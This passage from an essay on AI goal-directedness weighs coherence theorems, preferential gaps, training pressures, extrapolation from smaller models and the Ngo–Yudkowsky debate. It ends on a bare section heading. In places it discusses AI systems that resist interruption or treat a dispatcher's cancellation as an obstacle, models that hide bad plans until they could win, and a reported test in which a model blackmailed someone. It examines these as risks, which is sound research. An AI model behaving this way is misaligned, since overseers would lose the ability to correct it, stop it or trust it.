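Thornley's main objection concerns completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two options because it is indifferent or because it has a *preferential gap*, and we can tell which by making one option slightly better. If the vaccine system is indifferent between two identical vans, a £1 discount on one will make it prefer that van. Now suppose it has no preference between a delivery to a hospital in the north (N) and one to a clinic in the south (S). It might still have no preference if the hospital delivery would arrive an hour earlier. If so, the system has a gap, and its preferences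 are incomplete.

A dealer can try to exploit the gap. Let N− be the northern delivery an hour late, which the system ranks below N. The system starts with N. The dealer offers to swap N for S, and the system may accept because it has no preference between them. The dealer then offers to swap S for N−, and the system may accept again. If it accepts both swaps, it ends up with N− when it could have kept N.

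But its preferences don't require it to make both trades. Thornley proposes that such agents follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. After giving up N for S, the system refuses N−. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it did not prefer N− to S. Thornley shows that this policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness. The policy also never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one.

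An agent that follows the policy still isn't an expected-utility maximiser in the usual sense. If it starts with N and accepts S, S must have at least as much utility as N, and so more than N−. If it starts with S, it has turned nothing down and may accept N−, which would need at least as much utility as S. No single assignment of utilities to N, N− and S fits both cases.

Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so problems with the argument for completeness weaken the arguments for those axioms too. Designers may fill in the gaps in a system's preferences to stop it choosing arbitrarily between things they care about, but they might also want to leave some gaps. If the vaccine system had a gap between completing a delivery and stopping on the dispatcher's orders, it would have no preference that led it to spend anything on preventing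 a cancellation. Its preferences depend on its makers and its training, and the money pump argument does not establish what they will be.

### A utility function for anything

Suppose we grant all four axioms. It may still tell us nothing about how a system will behave, because the theorem does not say what the outcomes are. They can be whole histories, meaning complete records of everything that happens to the system and everything it does. For any system at all, we can then define

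*U(h) = 1 if, at every point in history h, the system does what it would in fact do there*

*U(h) = 0 otherwise*

In any environment, the system's actual behaviour produces a history with utility 1, and no behaviour can do better, so the system maximises expected utility. (If it acts partly at random, we give utility 1 to every history it might produce.) This also applies to the buyer of the vans. A history in which it pays £3 to get back its first van has utility 1, so by this standard it has lost nothing it cares about.

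In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Grace gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, with a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. Caring about histories isn't always perverse, however. A traveller who flies out and back pays an airline and ends up at home with less money, but hasn't been exploited, because they wanted the trip itself.

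Rohin Shah argued that maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed, because every behaviour maximises some utility function and not every behaviour is goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* argues that Shah missed an important connection between coherence and goals, but accepts his argument as technically sound. A utility function constructed to fit whatever a system does is also useless for prediction, since we have to know what the system will do before we can write the function down. To show that a system is goal-directed, an argument from coherence needs a further premise about what the system's preferences concern.

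### Caring about where things end up

The argument depends on the premise that the system has preferences over outcomes some way in the future, and not over the steps it takes to reach them. Wentworth and Lorell (2024) defend a version of this premise in *A simple toy coherence theorem*. In their setting, each action has one definite result, and only the state of the world at some final time has value.

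To see why this makes a difference, suppose a van can end the day at the hospital or the warehouse from either of two junctions. If it goes to the hospital from the first and the warehouse from the second, no ranking of final places explains both choices unless the two places rank equally, in which case any behaviour is optimal. If it goes to the hospital from both, a preference for the hospital explains its behaviour and predicts what it will do at a third junction. This utility function could therefore turn out to be wrong, whereas the trivial one fits any behaviour.

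The van's choices test the ranking only when different routes lead to the same place. If the van always starts from one depot and each final place has only one route to it, we can explain any route as the best way to wherever the van ended up.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that we can infer nothing about what an agent will do from coherent preferences over histories of actions and observations. In some other settings, he argues, coherence is evidence that the agent prefers to stay alive and keep its options open, because most final states are easier to reach from a position with many options.

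Wentworth and Lorell argue that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must act as though it were maximising utility over things far away. A commenter on their theorem objected that this assumes most of what coherence theorems are meant to prove. I think the objection is logically right, though the assumption may still hold for many systems. *Coherence of caches and agents* dismisses utility over whole trajectories as uninteresting because every system has one, but a reader warned against treating everything that lacks a coherent long-term goal as no more interesting than a rock. Someone can want to be out of debt eventually and also care about getting there honestly. A system that delivers vaccines could likewise care about the vaccine arriving and about never overriding a dispatcher, and consistency alone would not require it to drop the second concern.

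Whether a future system will care mainly about distant outcomes therefore depends on how people make it. Grace's conclusion that coherence is a force towards goal-directedness also depends on this, because a system can be pushed to correct only what counts as a loss under its own preferences.

### What training selects for

Developers already reward models for results, such as a program that passes its tests, without grading every step. Longer tasks should favour persistence more strongly. Suppose a task is a series of obstacles, and a system has a fixed chance of giving up at each one:

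| Chance of giving up at each obstacle | Finishes 10 obstacles | Finishes 100 obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% |

The more persistent system succeeds one and a half times as often as the other on the short task and about sixty times as often on the long one. Rewarding success on the long task will therefore reinforce the more persistent system's habits far more than the other's. This is a reason to expect goal pursuit in systems nobody has built yet, provided their makers still reward them for finishing long tasks.

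Richard Ngo's view of agency explains why the proviso matters. He argues that intelligence alone won't give a system the six abilities he associates with agency, and that a system will acquire them only if its training selects for them. A model trained only to answer questions might come to answer ones that no human can and still have hardly any of these abilities. Ngo compares such a model to the human visual system, which is very useful but has no goals of its own. He also cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find hardest is often easiest for machines. A machine that does scientific research might therefore be easier to build than one that wants things, even though research feels harder to us than wanting does.

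Ngo also sees pressures towards more agentic AI. Agents that consider the distant effects of their actions will tend to do better in complex environments, especially where they compete with one another. The broader a task, the more it helps a system to find methods it wasn't trained to use. If several kinds of training could produce very capable AI, he expects economic pressure to favour the kinds that produce more agentic systems.

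How far the resulting goals will reach is harder to predict. Suppose developers reward a system for solving maths problems, and during training it can only think about them, with no chance to acquire more computers. It could have learned to solve maths problems by any available means, or to solve them by thinking. Both goals fit its training equally well, as the coin and the right-hand wall did in CoinRun, but only the first gives it a reason to seize a data centre. Ngo thinks the narrower goal may be more natural for a task like this. Yet he also points out that some people try to influence events centuries from now, although evolution never selected their ancestors for caring about anything so remote.

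### One agent or several parts

Even if training and customers favour systems that get things done, the goal, the plan and the action need not all belong to one agent. People often divide them. A patient supplies the goal and a doctor supplies the plan. A company director relies on advisers who know more than the director does, and professional standards require those advisers to set their own interests aside. A map program plans a route to the destination its user chooses.

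A hospital could buy vaccine deliveries in the same way. One program would forecast traffic, another would propose routes, a dispatcher would choose one, and a third program would drive the vans. Together they would deliver the vaccine, but the program that proposes routes has no destination until someone provides one. People tend to picture an AI agent as a single thing with all these parts inside it because people are built that way.

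The usual reply is that competition will favour the single agent. A dispatcher who approves every route slows the vans down, and passing information between separate programs takes time and loses detail. If one company keeps its dispatcher and its rival doesn't, the rival may deliver faster and more cheaply. A careful developer can't prevent this by building a safer system unless that system can also win customers.

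This is a strong reason to expect more autonomy, but competition acts on the whole arrangement, because that is what the customer buys. Separate parts may be easier to inspect and replace, and software can pass a goal to a planner very quickly without a person in between. The customer also wants more than speed. A hospital that has changed its order wants the old delivery to stop, so a system that ignores cancellations is a worse product. If the parts work closely together, the whole may still pursue an outcome persistently even though no part does so alone, a possibility Ngo allows for. Market pressure may thus give us reason to expect that something will keep looking for a route to the hospital, but we can't infer from it where in the arrangement the goal is located.

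### What a general agent must know

One capacity does seem to follow from being good at many long tasks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. Their premises are:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the rules do not change.
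- The agent has at least two possible actions, can see the whole state, and does not act at random.
- Someone gives the agent a goal, which can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals or a choice between such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any agent could have.

Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Someone who can see only which actions the agent chooses for which goals can then calculate an estimate *P̂* such that

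*|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )*

If *P* is 0.7 and the agent does at least 90 per cent as well as possible on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the estimate is off by no more than about 0.07. With 1,001 sub-goals, the limit falls to about 0.02.

The proof works by making the agent bet. Suppose a drawbridge lets the van through on 70 per cent of attempts. We give the agent the goal of trying the bridge ten times and getting through either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. Its first action commits it to one of these outcomes. When *r* is 6, "more than six" is the better bet, with a probability of 65 per cent. When *r* is 7, "at most seven" is better, at 62 per cent. A perfect agent therefore changes its bet between 6 and 7, which it would do only if the true probability were between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred attempts, the switch would narrow this range to about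 one percentage point.

The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the next step. To choose well, such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover these probabilities from the agent's choices. Agents with goals that take more steps can also be ignorant of very rare events.

The premises are demanding, since a real system may do well on most goals and fail completely on a few. Richens and colleagues trained agents with this kind of uneven competence in a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. The researchers could still recover the world's rules with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents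 that act partly at random and to environments they can only partly see. Acting at random doesn't let an agent avoid learning about its world, though it makes the estimate we can extract from the agent less accurate. The paper also shows that the theorem requires competence at only a much smaller set of goals.

This theorem is more informative than the claim that a system maximises utility. We can assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that chooses at random, which need not have learned anything. Richens and colleagues start from measurable competence and conclude that the agent's behaviour must reflect the real environment.

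But a world model is different from a goal, which the theorem treats as an input. The same agent goes to the hospital or the warehouse, depending on which we ask for. Richens and colleagues also point out that they prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The premises largely rule out the agent having a strong goal of its own. If the vaccine system had such a strong goal of reaching the hospital that it went there when we asked for the warehouse, it would fail at one of the goals we gave it, and δ would rise. It could still have a goal of its own that never conflicted with the goals in the theorem, or one that it acted on only in situations the theorem does not cover, but the theorem gives no reason to expect either.

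### The extrapolator's circle

Arguments about training, by contrast, propose a causal chain in which rewarding a system for finishing long tasks gives it a lasting goal, and the goal leads it to resist interruption. If researchers found this chain in an existing model, when could they conclude that a future system will have it too?

Researchers who test chemicals on animals have the same problem. The philosopher Daniel Steel discussed it in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) and named one part of it the *extrapolator's circle*. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains it with a simple mechanism. Suppose that in one population X causes Y by way of Z:

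*X → Z → Y*

To infer from one population that X causes Y in a second, we need to know that the mechanism is the same in both. But if we already know that the mechanism holds in the second population, where X causes Z and Z causes Y, then we know that X causes Y there without studying the first.

If we assume that the two populations are alike until we learn otherwise, an extrapolation becomes easier to justify the less we know about either one, because we are aware of fewer differences. Trott notes this odd consequence in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Under this rule, a company that never examined its old models would be better placed to vouch for its new one than a company that had.

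Steel's solution is to compare only the stages where the populations are most likely to differ, preferably late stages through which any effect has to pass. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but was not found to do so in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer too, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which can itself cause liver cancer. Researchers could not ethically feed aflatoxin to volunteers, but they found that mice neutralise the poison very effectively at a late stage of metabolism, while rats and humans do not. They also found that it caused the same kind of mutation in human cells in a dish as in living rats. Rats were therefore a better guide to people than mice, and researchers had established this without tracing the whole process in a human body.

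This does not give us a full account of the target. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, points out that even when the method shows that a cause has an effect in the new population, several mechanisms might produce the same pattern of results. If we learned that longer training tasks make a new system more persistent, we still would not know whether it had acquired a lasting goal or many stubborn habits.

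Khosrowi adds a difficulty that matters more for AI. Predicting the effect of something nobody has tried is harder than explaining something that has already happened, as researchers did with aflatoxin after people had been exposed and some had fallen ill. Free bed nets reduce malaria where people hang them over their beds, but in some places people may use them for fishing. If nobody has handed out nets in a village, we have no statistics on how people there use them, but we can still test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask the villagers what they would do with a net. We can't test or question an AI system that nobody has built.

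### How far knowledge of training helps

AI developers have one advantage over malaria researchers, because they make the systems they want to predict. They choose the reward and the tasks, and can keep a record of every example. But this tells them only about the start of the causal chain, and Steel's method depends on comparing late stages. Earlier differences between two systems probably don't matter if the systems match at a late stage, but if they match only in how developers rewarded them, everything afterwards may differ, as it did in CoinRun.

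Developers can get closer to the late stages by training small models with the recipe they plan to use for a large one. These small models serve the same purpose as the human cells in a dish. If they learn to treat a cancelled delivery as one more obstacle, developers have good reason to expect trouble from the large model. If they don't, that is weaker evidence that the large model won't either, because a small model may be unable to find a way round a cancellation.

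Training is also gradual, so developers can test each partly trained version of a system and predict only as far as the next, which replaces one long extrapolation with many short ones. These predictions can still fail if a change along the way alters the mechanism they rely on. Steel's example is an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first almost everyone was better off. Then landowners found that hired machines harvested faster than labourers, and the wages, bonuses and feasts that had tied rich and poor villagers together declined. Someone who had understood the village perfectly before the project could still have predicted its effects wrongly. Similarly, a version of the vaccine system that can recognise tests may no longer respond to them as earlier versions did.

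These methods reduce the circularity by letting researchers study systems increasingly similar to the one they want to predict. The evidence improves as that system comes closer to existing, so researchers can make their most reliable predictions when they have the least time to act on them.

Richens and colleagues' theorem avoids the circularity because it applies to any mechanism that produces the required competence. If a company builds an agent that meets the premises, we can say now that the agent will encode a model of its world. No comparable theorem establishes that it will have a lasting goal of its own. When a system's training method hasn't been invented, we can't examine how training would shape its goals, so any prediction about them has to come from a theory general enough to cover methods we know nothing about.

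## The dispute over deep theory and advance predictions

In September 2021 Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky had a long typed conversation, partly about whether we already have a theory that general. Yudkowsky thought that expected utility describes a simple structure that any sufficiently capable system will have, however its makers train it. Ngo doubted that the idea was definite enough to support confident predictions about AI, and asked what it had successfully predicted.

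### A simple pattern in a large brain

Yudkowsky calls the structure consequentialism, by which he means choosing actions by forecasting their results. A consequentialist in this sense need not know that it is one. When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the instinct not to kill, Ngo observed that people don't experience it as a means to an end. Yudkowsky replied that this showed how poorly people understand their own consequentialism, and did not count it as a departure from it.

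Yudkowsky's favourite evidence is the Apollo programme, in which people whom evolution had shaped to run around the savanna went to the moon. Ngo thought that people act as consequentialists in a new environment only if it closely resembles the old one or they can reflect on what they are doing. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that although the human brain is large, what makes its behaviour coherent is simple, and a simple pattern can carry over to cases that are only weakly similar. If he is right, a vaccine-delivery system that has learned to compare forecasts, and not just memorised a list of detours, might cope with a flood it never encountered in training, but it might also treat a dispatcher's cancellation as an obstacle.

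Ngo cited Yudkowsky's own record as a reason for caution. Yudkowsky used to write a great deal about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design and the improved version then does the same. But companies then got powerful systems simply by using far more computing power. Yudkowsky replied that his argument was about what happens once AI is already very capable, and that something else happened first. He compared this to a start-up that worries about serving a million users but fails earlier because it can't hire enough programmers.

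Ngo pointed out that anyone who uses such an argument to forecast the future also assumes that nothing else will make the argument less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed and said that people should learn to state this assumption. It also matters for consequentialism, because even if all sufficiently capable systems are consequentialists, useful AI of another kind might arrive earlier and change what happens next. Yudkowsky allowed for surprises of this sort, which he called miracles, but put the chance that one would save us below 10 per cent.

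### Has it predicted anything?

Asked for successful predictions, Yudkowsky said that expected utility theory makes many, but that people had already reached them by shallower reasoning. One such prediction is that if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another. He compared this to evolutionary psychology's prediction that people enjoy sex, which impresses nobody because everyone already knew it, even though organisms could conceivably have wanted to roll down hills instead.

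Ngo agreed that fitting known facts is evidence for a theory. But he thought that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already have, and that advance predictions were about the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky objected that we have just two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and human beings, and have already seen what both can do. In his view, we can either reason carefully from these examples or profess modesty while relying on some other theory that we haven't stated. Without better information we still have to guess, he argued, though with less confidence.

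Known facts can support a theory, but how strongly they do so depends on what rival theories predict. People who maximise expected utility will look for a way round the regulation, but so will people who pursue a few goals clumsily and copy their neighbours. The example is evidence against the view that people want nothing in particular, but it does little to distinguish strict utility maximisation from looser accounts of goals. Those theories may disagree about what a very capable AI system would do.

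Yudkowsky did offer one advance prediction about AI. He predicted that a large neural network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to assign weights to features of outcomes and to possible futures, and will roughly multiply these weights together when it divides limited resources between competing plans. Researchers can look for this in existing models.

He also said that he would not be surprised to see online anime companions holding impressively humanlike conversations before AI ended the world. Such companions now exist. But he hadn't derived this expectation from expected utility theory, so their existence is no evidence for the theory.

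In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky tried to find a test on which they would disagree. Ngo asked what Yudkowsky had predicted between 2008 and 2015 about the abilities AI would have before it reached general intelligence. Yudkowsky could not think of any particular prediction, and he did not think his theory should have enabled him to make one. They considered giving someone at the 10th percentile of human intelligence an economics textbook for a month and comparing that person's answers with those of GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. Yudkowsky thought this would mostly test how well each could rearrange familiar sentences. He also would not have been impressed by a future model that used arguments it had read online to hold its own against an economics professor, or by one whose papers passed peer review, which he thought little of.

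Yudkowsky eventually suggested that systems without much general intelligence would be worse at science than even an unintelligent person. Ngo called this a strong prediction. It is hard to score because the two had not agreed how to measure general intelligence. Models have since become far better at science, but this counts against Yudkowsky only if they still lack much general intelligence.

### Fluid dynamics and the economy

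The argument continued in public comments, which *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* reproduces. Yudkowsky thought that Ngo was treating two kinds of idea as one. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and astronomers used it to find Neptune. Probability theory is more like arithmetic, a valid way of reasoning that we can use to organise what we know. The sensible question for Newton was how he knew that the planets moved as his equations required, not whether he could prove that calculus was a powerful piece of mathematics. Likewise, Yudkowsky said, we should ask how we know that a real system will end up close to the abstraction of a consequentialist.

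Ngo argued that before asking whether a system is close to an abstraction, we have to know that the abstraction makes sense outside the special cases for which people defined it. He compared asking how expected utility theory is wrong about AI to asking how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy. Some of the vocabulary carries over, since money flows and an economy can be more or less turbulent. But while water has to move twice as fast through a pipe that narrows to half its cross-section, nobody can say what has to double when a bank closes half its branches, so no observation of the bank could count against the theory. Ngo admitted that he was exaggerating, since he thought there was something important in consequentialism.

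Ngo's more realistic example was cultural evolution. Customs spread and change, and this has been crucial to human history. But he regarded "evolution" here as closer to an evocative metaphor than to a fundamental truth, and would not rely on it in a world where AI systems shape culture.

Ngo wanted advance predictions mainly to test whether a theory had a definite meaning. A metaphor is flexible enough to fit whatever happened, but someone who uses it to make a specific prediction beforehand has to give up that flexibility. Ngo said that hearing from Yudkowsky what consequentialism implied was much like hearing from the investor George Soros what followed from his theory of reflexivity, because he had no way to check the derivation.

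Expected utility theory is vulnerable to this criticism because any behaviour fits some utility function over whole histories. A defender can answer it by choosing in advance which outcomes the utility function depends on and keeping to them. Suppose the defender says that the vaccine system's utility depends only on where the vaccine is at midnight. If the system then passes up a faster route because the dispatcher asked it to, the defender can't add the dispatcher's wishes to the utility function and count the case as a success.

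### What a bacterium should not do

John Wentworth, who shared much of Yudkowsky's confidence in theories of this kind, responded in the comments with a prediction about bacteria. He had seen no experimental results on it, so he offered it as an advance prediction.

A bacterium can often turn one substance, A, into another, B, and back again. Both abilities are useful because some environments are rich in A and others in B. But if each conversion uses energy, a cell that runs both at once ends up with what it started with and less energy, like the buyer who paid to trade vans in a circle.

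Let *v(A)*, *v(B)* and *v(E)* be the values to the cell of a unit of A, of B and of energy. If turning A into B costs *e* units of energy and turning B into A costs *f*, both conversions are worthwhile only if

*v(B) ≥ v(A) + e × v(E)*

*v(A) ≥ v(B) + f × v(E)*

Adding the two lines and cancelling *v(A)* and *v(B)* gives

*0 ≥ (e + f) × v(E)*

A cell cannot gain from both turning A into B and turning B into A at the same time if each conversion uses energy and energy has a positive value. The cell should therefore suppress at least one of them. Suppose a unit of energy is worth 1, each conversion uses one unit, and A and B are worth 5 and 7. The cell gains by turning A into B, because it gives up 6 and gets 7, but turning B into A would give up 8 for 5. When the surroundings fill with B and its value drops to 3, the cell should switch to turning B into A.

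For one pair of substances, this is close to common sense. The theory also requires a single set of values to fit all the reactions a cell is promoting at a given time. Biologists could test this without knowing the values beforehand, by checking whether any set of positive values fits.

Wentworth also sketched a prediction involving probabilities. Suppose a unit of fat is worth 10 to an organism in a famine and 2 in a time of plenty. If the organism gives famine a weight of one quarter, a unit of fat stored now is worth ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 2 = 4. The same weights must apply to everything else it stores, so a mineral worth nothing in a famine and 8 in plenty should be worth 6. An organism that stored fat as though famine were likely, and the mineral as though famine were unlikely, would violate the theory.

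Wentworth expected some exceptions. A cell might burn energy to hold a substance at a steady level or to respond quickly to a change, especially where it uses the substance as a signal. He said that if biologists found both conversions running at once, they had probably discovered a useful function that nobody had understood.

A commenter objected that this made the theory impossible to refute, since its defenders could explain away a failed prediction. Wentworth replied that the explanation was itself a prediction, and that it would count heavily against expected utility theory if biologists investigated the anomaly and found nothing new.

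Astronomers have reasoned this way with and without success. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, they inferred that an unknown planet was pulling it, and found Neptune. They tried to explain Mercury's deviations with another planet, Vulcan, but never found it, and Einstein's theory later explained Mercury's path without one. Wentworth's reply is therefore sound, provided that biologists can recognise a failed search. They would need to say beforehand what counts as a useful function and how long they will look, because with enough ingenuity they could think of a use for almost anything a cell does.

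A success would still reveal little about whether AI systems will forecast and plan. Wentworth himself distinguished coherence from consequentialism. A system can use its resources consistently without pursuing distant outcomes, and it can pursue an outcome wastefully if it has resources to spare. A bacterium that never runs both conversions at once uses its resources consistently without planning ahead. It probably avoids waste because its wasteful competitors left fewer descendants.

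### Bernie Bankman's investors

Yudkowsky attacked people who dismiss theoretical arguments in the name of observation in his 2024 dialogue *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*. In it, a Spokesperson for Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated invites the public to invest with Bernie Bankman. Everyone who has withdrawn their money after two years has received 144 per cent of what they put in, a return of 20 per cent a year. The Spokesperson says that only elaborate theories about Bankman's hidden motives could lead anyone to expect a different result next time.

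An Epistemologist replies that the Spokesperson has a theory too. Bankman may be honest and investing brilliantly, or he may be paying old investors with new investors' money. We can observe neither his honesty nor his scheming, and both would have produced the same payments so far. In terms of probability:

*odds of honesty after the record = odds before × P(record | honest) ÷ P(record | scheme)*

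If the theories made the record equally likely, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who thought before looking at Bankman's payments that one such offer in twenty was honest should still think so afterwards.

A Scientist in the dialogue tries to defend the idea that expecting more of the same is at least more empirical. But he doesn't expect Bankman to keep paying 20 per cent a year after a nuclear war, so he already assumes that the record applies only in a certain context, and choosing that context takes a theory. The Epistemologist could equally say that the record covers only the stage at which a swindler attracts money. The Epistemologist does accept simple extrapolation for the mass of the electron, where we have no other evidence that bears on the next measurement.

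Yudkowsky then applies this to AI, which he imagines developing in stages. The first models are too simple to consider harming anyone. Later models openly state bad plans until their makers train them not to, and models after that are clever enough to show people what they want to see. In the last stage, a model calculates that it would win and acts. If AI develops like this, good behaviour at an early stage is little evidence of how a model will behave in the last.

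The dialogue shows that a good record isn't sufficient evidence by itself. It doesn't establish that AI will go through these stages, and Yudkowsky's Epistemologist admits that people have to argue about how the world probably is. We can win that argument about Bankman because we know from many other investments that Ponzi schemes are common and reliable returns of 20 per cent are extremely rare. We have no comparable record of superintelligent systems.

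### The empiricists' replies

Several readers complained that the Spokesperson was a poor empiricist, because a real one would look at all the evidence, including the history of fraud, and conclude without any deep theory that Bankman was probably a crook. Others answered that deciding whether to compare Bankman with his own past or with other people who made similar offers takes some theory. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that the two sides disagree about how well tested a theory has to be.

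Another reader objected that easy rules for extrapolation do exist in certain domains. One is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened on all *n* occasions so far, the probability that it will happen next time is

*(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)*

After fifty payments, the rule gives a probability of 51/52, or about 98 per cent, that the next one will be made. But it assumes that past and future cases are random draws from one unchanging source. That assumption fails for a scheme that needs ever more new investors, and for a series of AI models if each is more capable than the last.

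Readers also disagreed about whether anyone reasons about AI as the Spokesperson does about Bankman. One reviewer looked for examples and found none. Another offered Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) as an example. They run an AI company and had been told that their work would destroy the world. Their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attacks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

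Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory of superintelligence that also makes testable predictions about earlier systems. They do not ask for proof from an existing superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which produced creatures with tastes nobody could have foreseen, such as a liking for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, while training directly adjusts every connection in a network. They therefore expect training to shape motives much more predictably than evolution does.

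They also dispute Yudkowsky and Soares's examples of AI systems with alien drives, such as a model that blackmailed someone in a test and another that praised Hitler. They say these behaviours are bad but very human. This is a fair attempt to test the theory, though one reviewer pointed out that an alien mind trying to influence people would also use human language and methods.

Yudkowsky and Soares warn that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that one could be equally suspicious that a colleague's home-made cookies are poisoned. We dismiss that suspicion because we know so much about colleagues, just as we distrust Bankman because we know so much about investments. Both examples rely on experience with people, and we have no comparable experience with future AI systems.

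Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably treat bad behaviour as more informative than good. We expect a model trained to be pleasant to be pleasant whatever its motives, so we learn more when it makes a threat. We learn that the training did not fully work, but not that the model's motives are alien.

Some defenders of empiricism appeal to David Hume, who held that we learn what causes what from experience and never from abstract reasoning alone. They conclude that nobody should be confident about the effects of a superintelligence. But this uncertainty also limits how confident anyone can be that it is safe. If someone sees a 10 per cent chance that future evidence will justifiably convince them that the risk of catastrophe is at least 5 per cent, they must already put the risk at 0.5 per cent or more (0.1 × 0.05).

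### Steinhardt's middle position

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, set out a position between the two in a series of posts in 2022. *More Is Different for AI*, the introduction to the series, contrasts an Engineering approach to AI risk with a Philosophy approach. Engineers mostly extend trends they can measure, while philosophers rely more on thought experiments about very advanced systems. Steinhardt began with more sympathy for the engineers but came to think they were missing something.

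*Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022) argues that trends can break, drawing on the physicist Philip Anderson's observation that a change in quantity can produce a difference in kind. For example, researchers found in 2021 that training language models on tasks phrased as instructions made small models worse at new tasks but large models better. Anyone who had studied only small models would have got the direction of the effect on large models wrong.

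Yet Steinhardt also argued that empirical findings often survive such changes. Researchers discovered adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a neural network, in 2013, and nine years later these still affected every kind of network he knew of. In biology, a group of researchers studied viruses that infect bacteria, hoping to learn about more complex life, and made many of the founding discoveries of molecular biology. A commenter found this example less encouraging because those biologists already knew a lot about larger organisms. The commenter argued that an alien who had studied only bacteria might conclude that the intelligent beings on Earth reproduce by splitting in two.

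A reader of *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* said that all of Steinhardt's evidence of sudden changes came from engineering and asked him, as Ngo had asked Yudkowsky, whether the philosophers had predicted anything better. Steinhardt replied that each approach had its own strengths. He thought machine learning researchers typically gave empiricism 95 per cent of the weight and philosophy 5 per cent, and he recommended something closer to half and half.

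What each approach is used for matters more than how much of each is used. An engineer can measure how a model responds to cancelled deliveries, and a philosopher can ask whether it would respond the same way outside a test. Steinhardt accepted that measurements would be unreliable on an AI system already deceiving its makers. He wanted researchers to use measurements earlier, to steer training away from producing one.

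### Who has to prove what

One commenter on the 2021 debate thought Ngo was looking for a shortcut. The commenter argued that some theories, such as thermodynamics, follow from such basic facts that, once we understand them, we can hardly imagine a world in which they fail. On this view, a critic of such a theory has to identify a specific way the new case differs and show that the difference undermines the conclusion, rather than just complain that predictions are missing.

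Ngo answered that this misplaced the burden of proof. If we had to accept every deep theory of AI until we could refute it in detail, we would also have to accept theories that derive the future of AI from capitalism or from symbolic logic. Another commenter thought that counterexamples quickly refute bad grand theories. Ngo doubted this because, even if an AI system killed everyone, a believer in the theory based on capitalism could say that capitalism had always been growing more destructive.

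The comparison with thermodynamics also overstates Yudkowsky's claim. He said that if his case had been that strong, he would have told Ngo that the alternative was impossible, as he would with a perpetual motion machine. The mathematics of expected utility doesn't establish whether a particular AI system will satisfy its assumptions, so anyone who claims that the system will or won't satisfy them should give a reason.

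Yudkowsky complained, fairly, that people demand advance predictions selectively. He asked whether Ngo had applied the same standard to a well-known essay arguing that AI would transform the economy gradually. Ngo has since looked for his own mathematical theory of intelligent agency, in which an agent is a coalition of parts that may not share the same concepts. One part might produce a clever plan, and another might object that plans of that sort usually fail. He thinks that such a coalition would resemble an ideal reasoner as it approached perfection, but that his theory will describe agents better until then. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he adds that the principles of agency are the same at every scale, so we can learn about AI from economics, sociology and politics. This claim is at least as sweeping as anything he questioned in 2021, and it too needs to be tested by advance predictions.

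### What the author knows and the outsider doesn't

Ngo was asking what people should believe if they don't have time to acquire Yudkowsky's intuitions. He never said that Yudkowsky should give up his theory for lack of predictions. Yudkowsky thought that understanding utility as he did required exercises, such as working out how to drain money from each of a few dozen agents that seem to violate the theory. Someone who has done this may have good evidence that is hard to pass on. An outsider sees only that the theorist is confident, as are many theorists whose theories turn out to be worthless.

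Suppose that one in twenty people who are this confident in an untested grand theory is right, and that a correct theory would pass a certain test 80 per cent of the time and a wrong one 10 per cent of the time. The outsider starts with odds of 1 to 19 that the theory is correct. A pass multiplies those odds by 8, raising the probability to about 30 per cent, and a second independent pass raises it to about 77 per cent. The author, who may have had good private reasons to start at even odds, would reach about 89 per cent after the first pass. Both can be reasonable even though they disagree, and successful predictions bring their estimates closer together.

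Outsiders can also examine the argument for themselves, but only part of it. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had specific ideas about how to build general intelligence that affected his expectations. He did not want to reveal them because, if correct, they could help someone build it.

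## What existing models show about goals and coherence

Some of the systems that Ngo and Yudkowsky could only guess about in 2021 now exist. Researchers can give one a goal and watch what it does, question it thousands of times to see whether its preferences are consistent, and examine its internal activity while it chooses, so outsiders can rely less on how confident the theorists are.

### A language model in a maze

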